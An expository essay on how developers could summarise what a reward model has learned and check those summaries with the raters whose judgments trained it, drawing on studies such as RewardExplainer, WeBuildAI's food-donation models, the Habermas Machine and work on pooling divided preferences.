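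Findeis and colleagues tested a list of rules by giving it to a language model and asking the model to judge pairs that hadn't contributed to the rules. But language models tend to pick the same answers as people even without instructions, so a high score might not show that the list helped. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in a dataset called AlpacaEval. Without rules, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With rules drawn from 65 other reversed choices, it matched 66%. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for extracting rules and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. The rules helped GPT-4o predict the choices, but it still missed more than a third of them.

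Raters would need to know both how often each rule applies and how often it matches the choices in the data. "Select the response that provides a numbered list format" matched 73.4% of the AlpacaEval choices it applied to, but it applied to only 12.2% of pairs. In data from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name), a rule favouring overly long answers matched the choice only 57.1% of the time, but it applied to 97.1% of pairs, so it may well matter more to a model trained on that data.

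The list still doesn't show how to weigh the rules against each other, which is why the two ways of applying a list from the first section often picked different answers. It also doesn't show what raters were thinking. Findeis and colleagues point out that several lists may fit the same choices equally well. Some of their lists included a preference for verbose or redundant answers that raters probably hadn't followed consciously. Joan might approve the list she is shown and reject another that predicts just as well. A developer could run the procedure several times and see how much the lists differ before choosing one to send her. The rules may also miss preferences that weights would reveal. Movva and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their method, including the dislike of refusals on LMArena.

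In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read two answers and suggest why a particular reward model had scored one of them higher. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they merged the suggestions from 100 pairs into 15 general statements. One is that the model favours plain answers that avoid digression, and another is that it favours answers that go beyond the question to add background and wider implications. Both may be true of different requests, but a rater could endorse both and still not know which kind of answer the model would score higher when a user asks how to stop a dripping tap.

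### Answers with the model's verdicts

The developer could instead show raters some pairs of answers, mark which one the model scored higher, and ask whether it should have. This avoids having to name features. It can also be revealing, as in a pair that He and colleagues published with scores from RM-Mistral-7B. The user wanted to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One reply gave v = 4 with no working and scored 2.39. The other worked through the problem in numbered steps, arrived at v = 24, and scored 4.81. Removing the step-by-step explanation lowered the second reply's score by 3.59 points. Most raters could see from this example, without statistics, that the model had rewarded tidy working even though the answer was wrong.

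The cause of a score difference is clearer when two replies differ in only one respect. In another example, a user asked why cattle can fly, and the reply included a garbled claim that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the reply raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, even though the claim about wings remained.

It is hard to make such edits without changing something else. In one test, an edit intended to add an offer to clarify which kind of wave the user meant raised the score by 2.47 points. But the edit also replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, which may account for part of the gain. A developer should probably read every edited pair before sending it to raters.

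A few pairs can't show how general a pattern is. After seeing the equation, Joan might conclude that the model rewards shown working, or length, or a confident manner, and each conclusion would lead her to expect different verdicts on other pairs. Raters' opinions also depend on which pairs the developer selects. The same model could score the accurate answer higher in ten pairs and the longer answer higher in ten others, and raters who saw only the first set would form the opposite opinion of it from raters who saw only the second.

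Another way to choose cases is to look for pairs where the reward model scored the answer the rater rejected above the one she chose. This finds faults efficiently because the rater doesn't have to read hundreds of verdicts she agrees with. He et al. searched 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and kept a suggested explanation only if the model's scores contradicted the human preference and editing the answers changed the scores as expected. They found six suspicious scoring patterns, including rewards for padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own details.

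The habits seem to be real. The researchers made new training pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features, and retrained the model on these pairs mixed with ordinary comparisons. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same number of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2%, so apparently only 2.5 points of the gain came from targeting the habits.

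Raters aren't always right when a reward model contradicts them. Revel and colleagues found that their reward model contradicted the human choice in 26% of pairs. In the 18% of pairs where both the earlier and later versions of the model contradicted it, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with the human. The raters may have chosen hastily between similar answers, or the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may have made the same mistake. Asking the raters to look again could help separate these explanations. A reversed choice would suggest haste, while a good reason for keeping the choice would suggest a mistake shared by the models.

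Showing raters only disagreements makes the model look worse than it is, so the developer should also tell them that it matched their choices in, say, 74% of pairs. It also hides pairs where the model matched a rater's choice for the wrong reason. If Joan picks a long answer because it includes a warning, and the model scores it highly because it is long, she won't see that pair. To reveal the difference, the developer needs pairs in which the longer answer has no warning.

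### Testing the summary before raters see it

A developer can test a summary's faithfulness without involving the raters, by seeing whether someone who knows only the summary can predict what the reward model will do.

The developer collects new pairs, say 200, that weren't used to write the summary, and records which answer in each pair the reward model scores higher. A reader who hasn't seen the scores gets the summary and the two answers, and predicts the higher-scoring answer using only the summary. A second reader makes the same predictions without the summary. The second reader is needed because ordinary good sense already predicts many verdicts, which is also why Findeis and colleagues reversed their data. Suppose the second reader is right on 65% of the pairs and the first on 80%. The summary has then closed 15 of the 35 percentage points between the second reader's accuracy and a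 perfect score, or 43% of the gap.

The reader has to predict which answer in each pair the reward model scores higher, not which one the raters chose. The test should therefore catch a summary that describes the raters very well but the model badly. Raters' inconsistency doesn't limit the reader's accuracy, because a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time. With a complete summary, the reader could in principle predict every pair correctly.

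The choice of pairs can make a poor summary look good. In the accuracy-and-length example, a reader told that "the model rewards accuracy" would predict the model's preference correctly on about 80% of ordinary pairs, assuming she could tell which answer was more accurate. On pairs where the more accurate answer is shorter, she would be right only 59% of the time. A reader who also knew that one unit of length offsets 0.75 units of accuracy would do almost perfectly on both sets. The developer should therefore include plenty of pairs where the features in the summary favor different answers, and pairs where they conflict with obvious rivals such as length, and report the results on these pairs separately.

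People can act as readers. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) showed annotators five of the features an image classifier used to recognise a type of object, then asked them to predict its output. When the classifier relied on relatively few features, annotators could predict its choice even when it misclassified the image. The test needs readers who can do this, because a reader who simply picks the better answer will miss the reward model's mistakes.

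Language models are cheaper than human readers and may be adequate. *C²R* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, had three people repeat a task in which GPT-5-mini used descriptions of features to predict when those features would be active. The people and GPT-5-mini made the same prediction 97.3% of the time, but the scores computed from their predictions correlated at only 0.74. Easy cases in which a feature was plainly absent may partly explain the high agreement. Predicting which of two long answers a reward model scores higher is also a different task, so it would be sensible to have a few people repeat part of the test.

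He and colleagues ran a version of the prediction test on three reward models. A language model read one description at a time and picked the answer that fitted it better. With their best system, up to 91.6% of these picks matched the answer the reward model had scored higher. But the test used the same pairs that the descriptions came from. When the system wrote each description, it already had the result and had to name something the winning answer had more of, so the description would tend to fit the winner better even if that feature had no effect on the score. The figure shows that the descriptions were clear and usually fitted the winning answer better, but not that they would predict the reward model's verdicts on new pairs.

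Their second test was much harder to pass. They had a language model add the described feature to the losing answer and remove it from the winning one, then rescored both with the reward model. With the fully trained versions of their system, the losing answer's score rose and the winning answer's score fell for only about 38 to 48% of descriptions. If the edits had moved scores at random, both would have moved the right way about 25% of the time. In a smaller check, the language model that made the edits and a second language model both rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, so careless editing probably doesn't explain most of the failures. More than half of the descriptions therefore named a difference that didn't reliably affect the score in both directions.

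A developer should run both tests, since editing shows whether a feature affects the score and prediction shows whether the summary covers enough of what the model does. In the two-feature example, "the model rewards accuracy" would pass the editing test every time, because making an answer more accurate always raises its score. Only the prediction test, on pairs where accuracy and length conflict, would show that the summary leaves out length. The prediction test also catches summaries like "the model favours helpful answers", which nearly anyone would accept but which barely help a reader predict which answer the model will prefer.

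The tests apply to the exact wording that raters will see. If a developer tests a list of 15 weighted rules but sends raters a one-sentence version, that sentence needs its own test. For the two-feature model, a sentence like this might pass: "Of two equally long answers, the model favours the more accurate one, but a longer answer often beats a more accurate one." Joan might not endorse that, even if she was happy with "the model rewards accuracy".

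## A case in which people judged models of their own decisions

The fullest precedent for showing people a model of their own choices comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Its dispatchers decide who gets each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against driving distance.

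*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteers decided how to strike that balance themselves. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 23 participants, and the models voted on where donations should go. Fifteen participants also compared the model learned from their choices with one they had written, and said which represented them better.

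### Two models of each person

Participants first made 40 to 50 comparisons on a website. Each comparison described two randomly generated organisations, and the participant picked the one that should get the donation. The descriptions used eight factors, including travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate, the number of clients and the weeks since the last donation. The researchers had chosen the factors that came up most often in earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders and had reliable data.

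Software then estimated a weight for each factor, and an organisation's score was the weighted sum of its factors, as in the accuracy-and-length example. The researchers turned score gaps into probabilities with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses a bell curve instead of the logistic function. Each learned model was in effect a very small reward model trained on one rater's judgments.

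In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to the same factors. They adjusted the rules after trying them on three to five comparisons. Writing the rules changed some people's minds. V1, a volunteer, had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, but decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the software could retrain their learned models.

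Before the third session, participants answered 50 new comparisons, which the researchers used to test both models. A researcher then spent 60 to 90 minutes going through the results with each person. Participants saw the models, labeled X and Y, as graphs of how many points each factor added, and saw how often each model agreed with their answers. They went through every comparison in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, while the researcher worked out the scores on paper. The researcher revealed which model was which only after participants had chosen.

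The graphs showed practically everything in the learned model, so a participant who rejected them was rejecting the model itself. If Joan rejected a summary of a reward model, however, the problem might be in the summary rather than the model.

### Choice and accuracy

Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The table shows how often each model matched the participant's answers to the 50 new comparisons. F stands for charity staff, R for recipient organisations, V for volunteers and D for donors. F1, who chose the learned model, is missing because she didn't answer the new comparisons.

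| Participant | Learned model | Own rules | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 92% | 68% | +24 |
| D2 | 86% | 68% | +18 |
| R2 | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| V1 | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| D4 | 78% | 68% | +10 |
| R1 | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| V3 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| R3 | 78% | 70% | +8 |
| F3 | 92% | 86% | +6 |
| R5 | 94% | 92% | +2 |
| R7 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| V4 | 78% | 82% | −4 |
| V6 | 68% | 88% | −20 |
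| V5 | 56% | 80% | −24 |

The learned models averaged 83% accuracy in predicting people's answers, and the written rules averaged 78%. Each answer counts for two percentage points, so R5's two models differed by only one answer. The written rules were more accurate for only three people, so at least two of the five who chose their own rules chose ones that predicted their answers no better than the learned model did.

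V5's learned model did little better than guessing. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to have low accuracy when participants said they were applying their rules inconsistently, though this evidence is only anecdotal.

Ten out of 15 is weak evidence of a preference. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would still have occurred about 30% of the time. Participants also knew the agreement scores before they chose, so some may simply have picked the model with the higher score. All but one said they cared most about how closely a model represented their beliefs, but a high score is an obvious reason to think that it does. Hiding the scores until after the choice would have made the choice more informative.

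### Why some people preferred their own rules

Many of the ten who chose the learned model had built it more recently than their rules, so it was closer to their current views. Others felt that it weighed the factors with more nuance. Some preferred its linear scoring to their own rules, which often changed scores in steps.

Four of the five who chose their own rules objected to what the other model had learned. They thought their rules were better at weighing relevant factors and excluding irrelevant ones. One learned model, for example, gave steadily more points to larger organisations.

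An objection like that may well be correct, because a linear model can't represent some preferences. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. A straight line can only rise, fall or stay flat, so a linear model can't fit that pattern, however many comparisons a person answers. Lee and colleagues tried a version with curves, which captured people's preferences about size better but predicted their choices slightly less well overall. They think this was probably because it had more weights to estimate from the same small number of answers. They kept the straight lines, which were also easier to explain.

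Choosing the version that predicted best therefore produced models that were wrong about some people in a way those people could see. The same could happen with a reward model. Even if the summary is faithful and the model predicts well, Joan could still be right that she doesn't judge answers that way.

R2, who directs a shelter and food pantry, had a different objection. His learned model matched 45 of his 50 answers, and his own rules matched 38. He chose his rules anyway because he didn't trust his answers to the comparisons, or a model built from them, so the model's closer match didn't persuade him. He thought policy should come from principles, not from case-by-case decisions.

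R2 could have recognized his choices in the learned model but not endorsed them, and refused to let it represent him. Collecting more comparisons from a rater who objected on these grounds wouldn't help, because the developer would only get a more accurate model of choices she didn't stand by.

F3, a member of the charity's staff, made the opposite choice. Her written rules favoured organisations in areas with low incomes and high poverty. The comparisons reminded her of real dispatching decisions, and she found herself concentrating on practical matters such as travel time. She liked her rules for pushing her beyond operational thinking, but chose the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice.

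When asked which model best represented their thinking, R2 chose the one that matched his principles and F3 chose the one that matched her practice. The question doesn't distinguish between recognizing your own decisions in a model and endorsing it. If the researchers had asked R2 separately which model described his past choices and which should vote for him, he might have given different answers. The second question was arguably the important one here because the chosen models would help allocate food.

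Like F3, other participants thought differently during the two tasks. Many found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, while V1 called writing rules "robotic". Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules encourages more abstract and idealistic thinking. If so, a written summary could make a reward model look less faithful to raters than it is. Joan chose between particular answers about dripping taps, but a list of general rules would encourage her to think about good answers in general. Going through individual cases as well, as the researchers did in Pittsburgh, probably reduces this problem.

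### What else could explain the choices

The learned models had an advantage that an ordinary reward model wouldn't have. Most participants retrained theirs after writing their rules, when they had just worked out what they believed. The software may therefore have partly learned the written rules, refined by another 50 to 100 decisions. The written rules were also the older of the two models by the time of the test comparisons. Raters don't normally write down their principles halfway through a project, so they may find it harder to recognise what a reward model learns from them.

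The researchers asked each participant to choose between two models, both introduced as ones the participant had made, and never included another person's model. A participant might have thought the chosen model was an excellent match for their decisions or only the better of two poor matches. Another person's model might have seemed just as familiar, since the participants agreed about a lot. All of them gave priority to poorer areas and to areas with worse access to food, and travel distance was among the top three factors in every group's average model.

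People may also adjust to a description that has nothing to do with them. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked participants 14 questions, then gave them a random assessment of their morality that they were told came from AI. Participants who were told they would care more about life expectancy then favoured patients with higher life expectancy when deciding who should get a kidney. The effect was stronger when the assessment was attributed to expert psychologists. In Pittsburgh, the models did come from participants' own work, and going through each model's errors should have made a bad description harder to accept. But the options didn't include a stranger's model, so we can't tell how much of the approval came from participants adjusting to the description they were given.

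The 15 participants were also unusual. Three were the charity's staff, and the other 12 had responded to an email from the charity. All 15 kept coming back over several months, while eight others dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. One of the 15, V4, was a couple who took part together and shared a model.

Participants could object to the weights, but not easily to the choice of factors. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers on involving people in the design of AI and found that most projects consulted people on particular settings and left the main decisions to the designers. It adds that when a method combines people's rankings of options, experts have often fixed the options beforehand. This criticism applies only partly to the food charity, where the factors came from interviews with stakeholders. Even so, F3 mentioned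 that one recipient loved peaches and made pies with them, information the computer would never have. Both of her models lacked it, so choosing between them couldn't reveal it.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they used only eight to ten features, all easy to understand, and that models with hundreds of features would need new techniques. A reward model differs from what they tested much more than those larger models do, because its features have no names.

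### Agreeing with a general description

People readily accepted descriptions of their reasoning that contained no specific weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant discussed which facts about patients mattered, then chose between two patients in three comparisons while thinking aloud. The patients differed in factors such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents and time on the waiting list. The interviewer then described five ways of deciding and asked how well each matched the participant's own, from "not at all" to "perfectly".

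Two of the five were informal versions of models that researchers build. One was to give each feature a priority weight and add or compare the weights, which is roughly a linear model. The other was to apply a series of if-then statements with cut-offs, which is roughly a decision tree. The remaining three were going with your gut, choosing the option you would regret least, and choosing the one that would give you the most satisfaction or pride. Most participants said the weights matched their process best, with the if-then statements second.

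But nobody had fitted a model to these participants, so they approved only a type of model. When the interviewer asked about their weights, they could say which features counted for more but couldn't give precise figures. Joan might likewise agree that she weighs accuracy against length but have no opinion on whether one unit of length should make up for 0.75 units of accuracy. The food charity's participants did assign exact points, but they had about an hour, printed materials and test cases.

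The reasons participants gave during the comparisons often didn't fit a linear model. P18 cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two. P2 and P11 thought child dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. A linear model adds the same number of points for each dependent, whatever the age of the patient or the dependent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, and that rule-based models would also need tailoring to each person.

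Some of their examples are weaker evidence against linear models than others. P17 reported giving more weight to time on the waiting list in one comparison because the patients were more alike in other ways. A model with fixed weights would behave similarly, since waiting time is more likely to decide a comparison when the patients differ little otherwise. P17 may therefore have perceived a constant weight as a changing one.

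Three comparisons are far too few to show how well a linear model would have predicted the choices of anyone interviewed. In Pittsburgh, linear models predicted people quite well even though several had preferences about size that no straight line could represent. So the two studies don't really conflict. A linear model can predict someone well even if she doesn't reason linearly, and she may still say that "weighing the features" fairly describes what she does.

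As with R2 and F3, it was often unclear what participants were approving. Many of the 20 participants mixed up the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as policy. The interviewers encouraged this by asking them to imagine serving on a hospital committee that was writing new rules. Keswani and colleagues concede that the five descriptions weren't very useful and that they learned more from participants' reasons for particular choices.

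Four of the 20 participants also changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. P8 and P11 did so when the interviewer asked why dependents did or didn't matter. P13 had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't count, but began to use them as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. Six participants, possibly including some of these four, expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments.

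These changes make a member check harder to interpret, because asking Joan why she favours long answers may lead her to stop favouring them. If she then rejects the summary, she may be reporting a view she formed during the check. Four cases in a sample of 20 are too few to say how common this would be among raters, and kidney allocation is more troubling than most questions people ask a chatbot. A developer could ask raters whether their view had changed since they made the comparisons, although they may not always know.

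### Seeing the group's models

After participants at the food charity had chosen their individual models, the researchers showed them everyone else's. The models were going to vote by the Borda rule, in which each model ranks all the possible recipients. With ten recipients, the first gets nine points, the second eight, and so on down to zero, and the recipient with the most points across all the models goes to the top of the list. On average, participants gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

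The vote used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who left before the third session. So about a third of the models represented people who never had the chance to compare their model with rules of their own.

In the fourth session, participants saw graphs comparing their own model with each group's average. They then tried out the software and discussed how far its recommendations reflected their own model. On average, staff gave much more weight to travel time and the last donation than to anything else. The other groups gave roughly equal weight to everything except the size of the organisation, on which opinions were divided.

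Most reactions were positive. Eight participants were reassured to find that others shared their guiding principles, and three were pleased to see differences, which V4 called "the point of democracy". Seeing the averages also corrected some assumptions. F2, a staff member, had expected volunteers to care a great deal about short drives, but they gave travel time less weight than she had thought. She wondered whether she had mostly been hearing from the ones who complained.

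V6, a volunteer, was troubled to see that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She called the algorithm fair because people had created it collectively, but she inferred that the staff believed in different principles, and she trusted the charity less because of it. She had worked hard on her own model and couldn't tell whether others had been "thoughtful enough to really put the effort into their models". She was glad that a person would make the final decision, but she still trusted the algorithm overall, so a survey asking only whether she accepted the pooled result would have missed her concerns.

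V6 may have been partly wrong about the staff. F3's written rules had favoured poorer areas, much as V6 wanted, but the model learned from her decisions leaned towards travel time. At least one of the three staff members therefore shared V6's priorities as an ideal, but the average of the staff's models couldn't show that. Raters who see how another group judged may likewise infer what that group values from weights that describe only how its members chose.

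Every participant said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Their reasons concerned how the researchers had built the algorithm more than whether its weights were right. D2 considered it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. R2 was content with the voting method partly because he couldn't think of another one. These are reasonable grounds for accepting a decision procedure, but not evidence that the combined model represents the group accurately.

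The researchers also ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers, and the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Donations went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%. The staff whose weights had worried V6 held almost half the votes, but by her own priorities the algorithm still improved on the dispatchers' decisions.

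## Checking a model trained on many people

V6 could compare the staff's average weights with her own because the researchers had fitted a separate model to each participant. An ordinary reward model has one set of scores for everyone, so Joan has no model of her own to compare it with. If she reads an accurate summary of the shared model and says "that's not me", she may well be right, even if the developer made no mistakes.

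### An average that fits nobody

Suppose 100 raters compare brief answers with detailed ones. Sixty prefer brief answers, and the other 40, including Joan, prefer detailed ones. Each rater chooses their preferred kind 90% of the time. If everyone judges the same number of pairs, brief answers win (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 58% of the comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 58% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32, in favour of brevity. A model fitted to a single rater would have a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, in favour of brevity if the rater were one of the 60 and detail if the rater were one of the 40.

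"The model slightly prefers brevity" is therefore a faithful summary of the model, but none of the 100 raters slightly prefers brevity, so all of them could truthfully reject it as a description of themselves. The model still gives the right probability for a comparison made by a rater picked at random.

The pooled data would look the same if every rater chose brief answers 58% of the time, in which case the summary would describe everyone. A developer can tell the two situations apart if the records show who made each choice. Over 20 comparisons, a typical rater in the divided group would pick the brief answer either about 18 times or about twice, while nearly everyone in the uniform group would pick it between 7 and 16 times.

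The model also gives more weight to raters who judge more pairs. If the 40 raters who prefer detail each judged twice as many pairs as the others, the brief answer would win 62 of every 140 comparisons, or 44%. The model would then score the detailed answer slightly higher, although most raters prefer brevity.

When there are more than two lengths to choose from, pooling people's choices can favour one that nobody likes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, imagine one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot. If a model treats their choices as coming from a single person, it learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

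They also tried this with sentences, using two simulated annotators. One preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other preferred 30 to 50. A language model trained on a mixture of their choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model trained on either annotator's choices alone. When the choices came from a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the language model learned to write both. The medium sentences therefore came from treating two annotators as one. Real raters are messier than simulated ones, but this is the closest published parallel to the brevity example.

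A minority can also win less than its share of disputed cases, even when everyone reports their preferences honestly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) found this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, where they analysed a method that averages the weights of two groups. Within each group, everyone had the same preferences. Their formulas imply that a 40% minority would win about 37% of disputes if the groups agreed on half of all cases, but only about a quarter if they agreed on one case in six.

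In the brevity example, the groups want opposite things on the only feature that matters, so the 40 win no disputes. The brief answer always gets the higher score, and a chatbot trained on those scores will tend to be brief with everyone. Feffer and colleagues' result depends on a symmetrical spread of cases, and fitting a reward model isn't quite the same as averaging weights. Even so, a developer who tells raters about a slight preference should probably add that it could have a large effect on the chatbot.

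### Three questions for a rater

A developer could ask raters whether a model trained on many people's judgments reflects their own judgments, whether it describes the group fairly, and whether they would accept it as the rule for everyone. The same rater could reasonably say yes to one question and no to another.

Joan should say no if the developer asks whether the summary describes her. A rater who prefers brief answers might also say no, because "slightly" is far too weak. But some raters will ignore that word and consider only the direction of the preference, in which case 60 will say yes and 40 will say no. Both patterns suggest that the summary should mention the split, but neither shows that the developer fitted the model badly.

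To judge whether the summary describes the group fairly, Joan would need evidence about the other raters, such as a chart of how often each chose the brief answer. She would then probably say that "60 raters preferred brief answers and 40 preferred detailed ones" is a fairer description. Anyone with the chart could make that judgment, so raters have no special advantage here, though Joan might know something useful about the project, such as that the guidelines changed halfway through.

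Endorsement depends on whether a rater would accept the rule for everyone, and this is the most important question if raters have authority. Joan might accept brief answers because users can always ask for more. A rater who likes brevity might object on behalf of people who need step-by-step help. The developer should ask raters to accept or refuse a description of what the chatbot will do, such as "The chatbot will usually give brief answers", because hardly anyone will have a view on a score gap of 0.32.

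### What people have approved

Nobody seems to have asked these three questions of the raters whose judgments trained a reward model, but researchers have asked people to judge other things made by combining their views.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. UK residents in small groups, usually of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Participants rated and ranked several statements produced this way, criticised the one they had collectively ranked highest, and then judged revised versions.

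In one experiment, 439 people in 75 groups compared the system's statements with statements by human mediators. The mediators were group members who had some training and were promised a bonus. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. They also reported stronger personal agreement with it.

The researchers also asked 155 outside judges about the statements. The judges thought the system captured the majority's view better, but their answers showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the statements that people personally agreed with more weren't clearly fairer summaries of the group's opinions.

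In the main experiments, participants chose the final group statement as the best expression of their current view in 66.6% of rounds, and their own original opinion in 33.3%. This is surprising, because in 60.3% of rounds they also said that their view hadn't changed. Perhaps the group statement often expressed their view better than they had managed to in five minutes. It was probably also much longer, since the system's statements averaged 126 words in the comparison with human mediators, while people's own opinions averaged 65.

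This is fairly good evidence that people can recognise their own views in something that combines several people's. But the participants were judging prose, which can describe both what most of the group wants and what others worry about. A reward model can't do that when it scores a brief answer against a detailed one. Tessler and colleagues also point out that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without entirely sharing its view. The participants judged only the statements. Having them judge the reward model's predictions of their own rankings would have been much closer to a member check.

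In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) came closer to asking whether people accept how their views were combined. They recruited 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. A chatbot interviewed each person about what an AI should consider when answering a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about having an abortion. It then wrote a "values card" that briefly described what the person pays attention to in such a choice.

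Participants then read stories about someone moving from one value to another and said whether the person had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed each person their own value beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Of those asked, 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The second figure is better evidence because people were judging a specific result, and some accepted one that went against them. The equivalent for Joan would be learning that her preference for detail had lost to brevity by 60 to 40, and saying whether that was fair.

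However, the question about fairness showed each participant only three of the 85 values. Even with the few others they had seen earlier, that is too little to judge whether the graph fairly represented all 500 people. GPT-4 had also written the stories to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they acknowledge that the graph's full legitimacy would also depend on what people thought of such a model's behaviour.

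The clearest evidence that approval and recognition can differ comes from an experiment with AI agents that speak on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 US participants helped divide budgets among AI policy priorities. Each person tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the remaining one, a single AI model interviewed them and set the budget by itself, also drawing on mock interviews with four invented people.

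Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated the two kinds of discussion about equally fair. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but these accuracy ratings explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between speaking and being represented. People can evidently prefer to speak for themselves even when they recognise their views in a representative. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled".

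Participants judged the process and their own agent, so their judgments don't show whether the final budget fairly represented a group. Each participant was the only person in the group, alongside AI agents, so there were no other people's views to represent. Being represented also shifted participants' own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points, so those who agreed with the result may have been agreeing with a view they had only just adopted.

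Anthis and colleagues also ran 1,000 discussions in which language models played all the people. Afterwards, each simulated person looked for the rule they had most wanted, and found it in their own group's policy in 90% of cases and in another group's policy in 69%. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but a pooled result can seem representative to someone whose views had no part in it, because most groups want similar things.

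### Preferences that nobody could express

A common objection to combining preferences is that people can only choose from what they are offered. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this argument about San Francisco's public schools. Families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as efficiently as possible. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. By 2018 it had voted to redesign the system, partly because schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

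A council of African American parents wanted high-quality programmes in their own neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to go elsewhere for a good school. Parents couldn't express that by ranking the existing schools. Some parents also had no car and no school bus route, so their rankings partly reflected which schools they could reach.

Raters are in a similar position because they choose between two answers they didn't write. If Joan thinks a chatbot should leave a medical question to a doctor, but both answers offer a diagnosis, neither choice records her objection. A summary based on the comparisons will leave out her objection, even if it describes the model accurately.

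People seem to want things that comparisons record badly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it: some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. Nearly all of these people would probably endorse "the model favours truthful answers", but many would then be unhappy with the answers it treated as truthful.

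Some participants asked for opposite things. Of the 15% who mentioned how human-like an AI should be, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% didn't. Other requests were conditional, such as avoiding abusive language "unless expressly requested". The percentages are rough because two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, and participants wrote just a few sentences about whatever came to mind.

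Conditions like these could change how we interpret the brevity example. Perhaps all 100 raters want brief answers to factual questions and detailed answers to requests for instructions, but 60 of them were mostly given factual questions. A reward model receives the request as well as the answer, so it could learn this rule from the same comparisons. A summary that mentioned only brevity would make the raters seem divided when they actually agreed.

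Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources, and they suggest ways to let people say more. Families could weight features such as distance and language programmes, or comment on the system's settings, such as which children get priority. Public deliberation could settle what the system is for and which features families get to weigh. Before asking raters to judge summaries, a developer could similarly ask them which features a summary should cover and whether the annotation guidelines are sensible.

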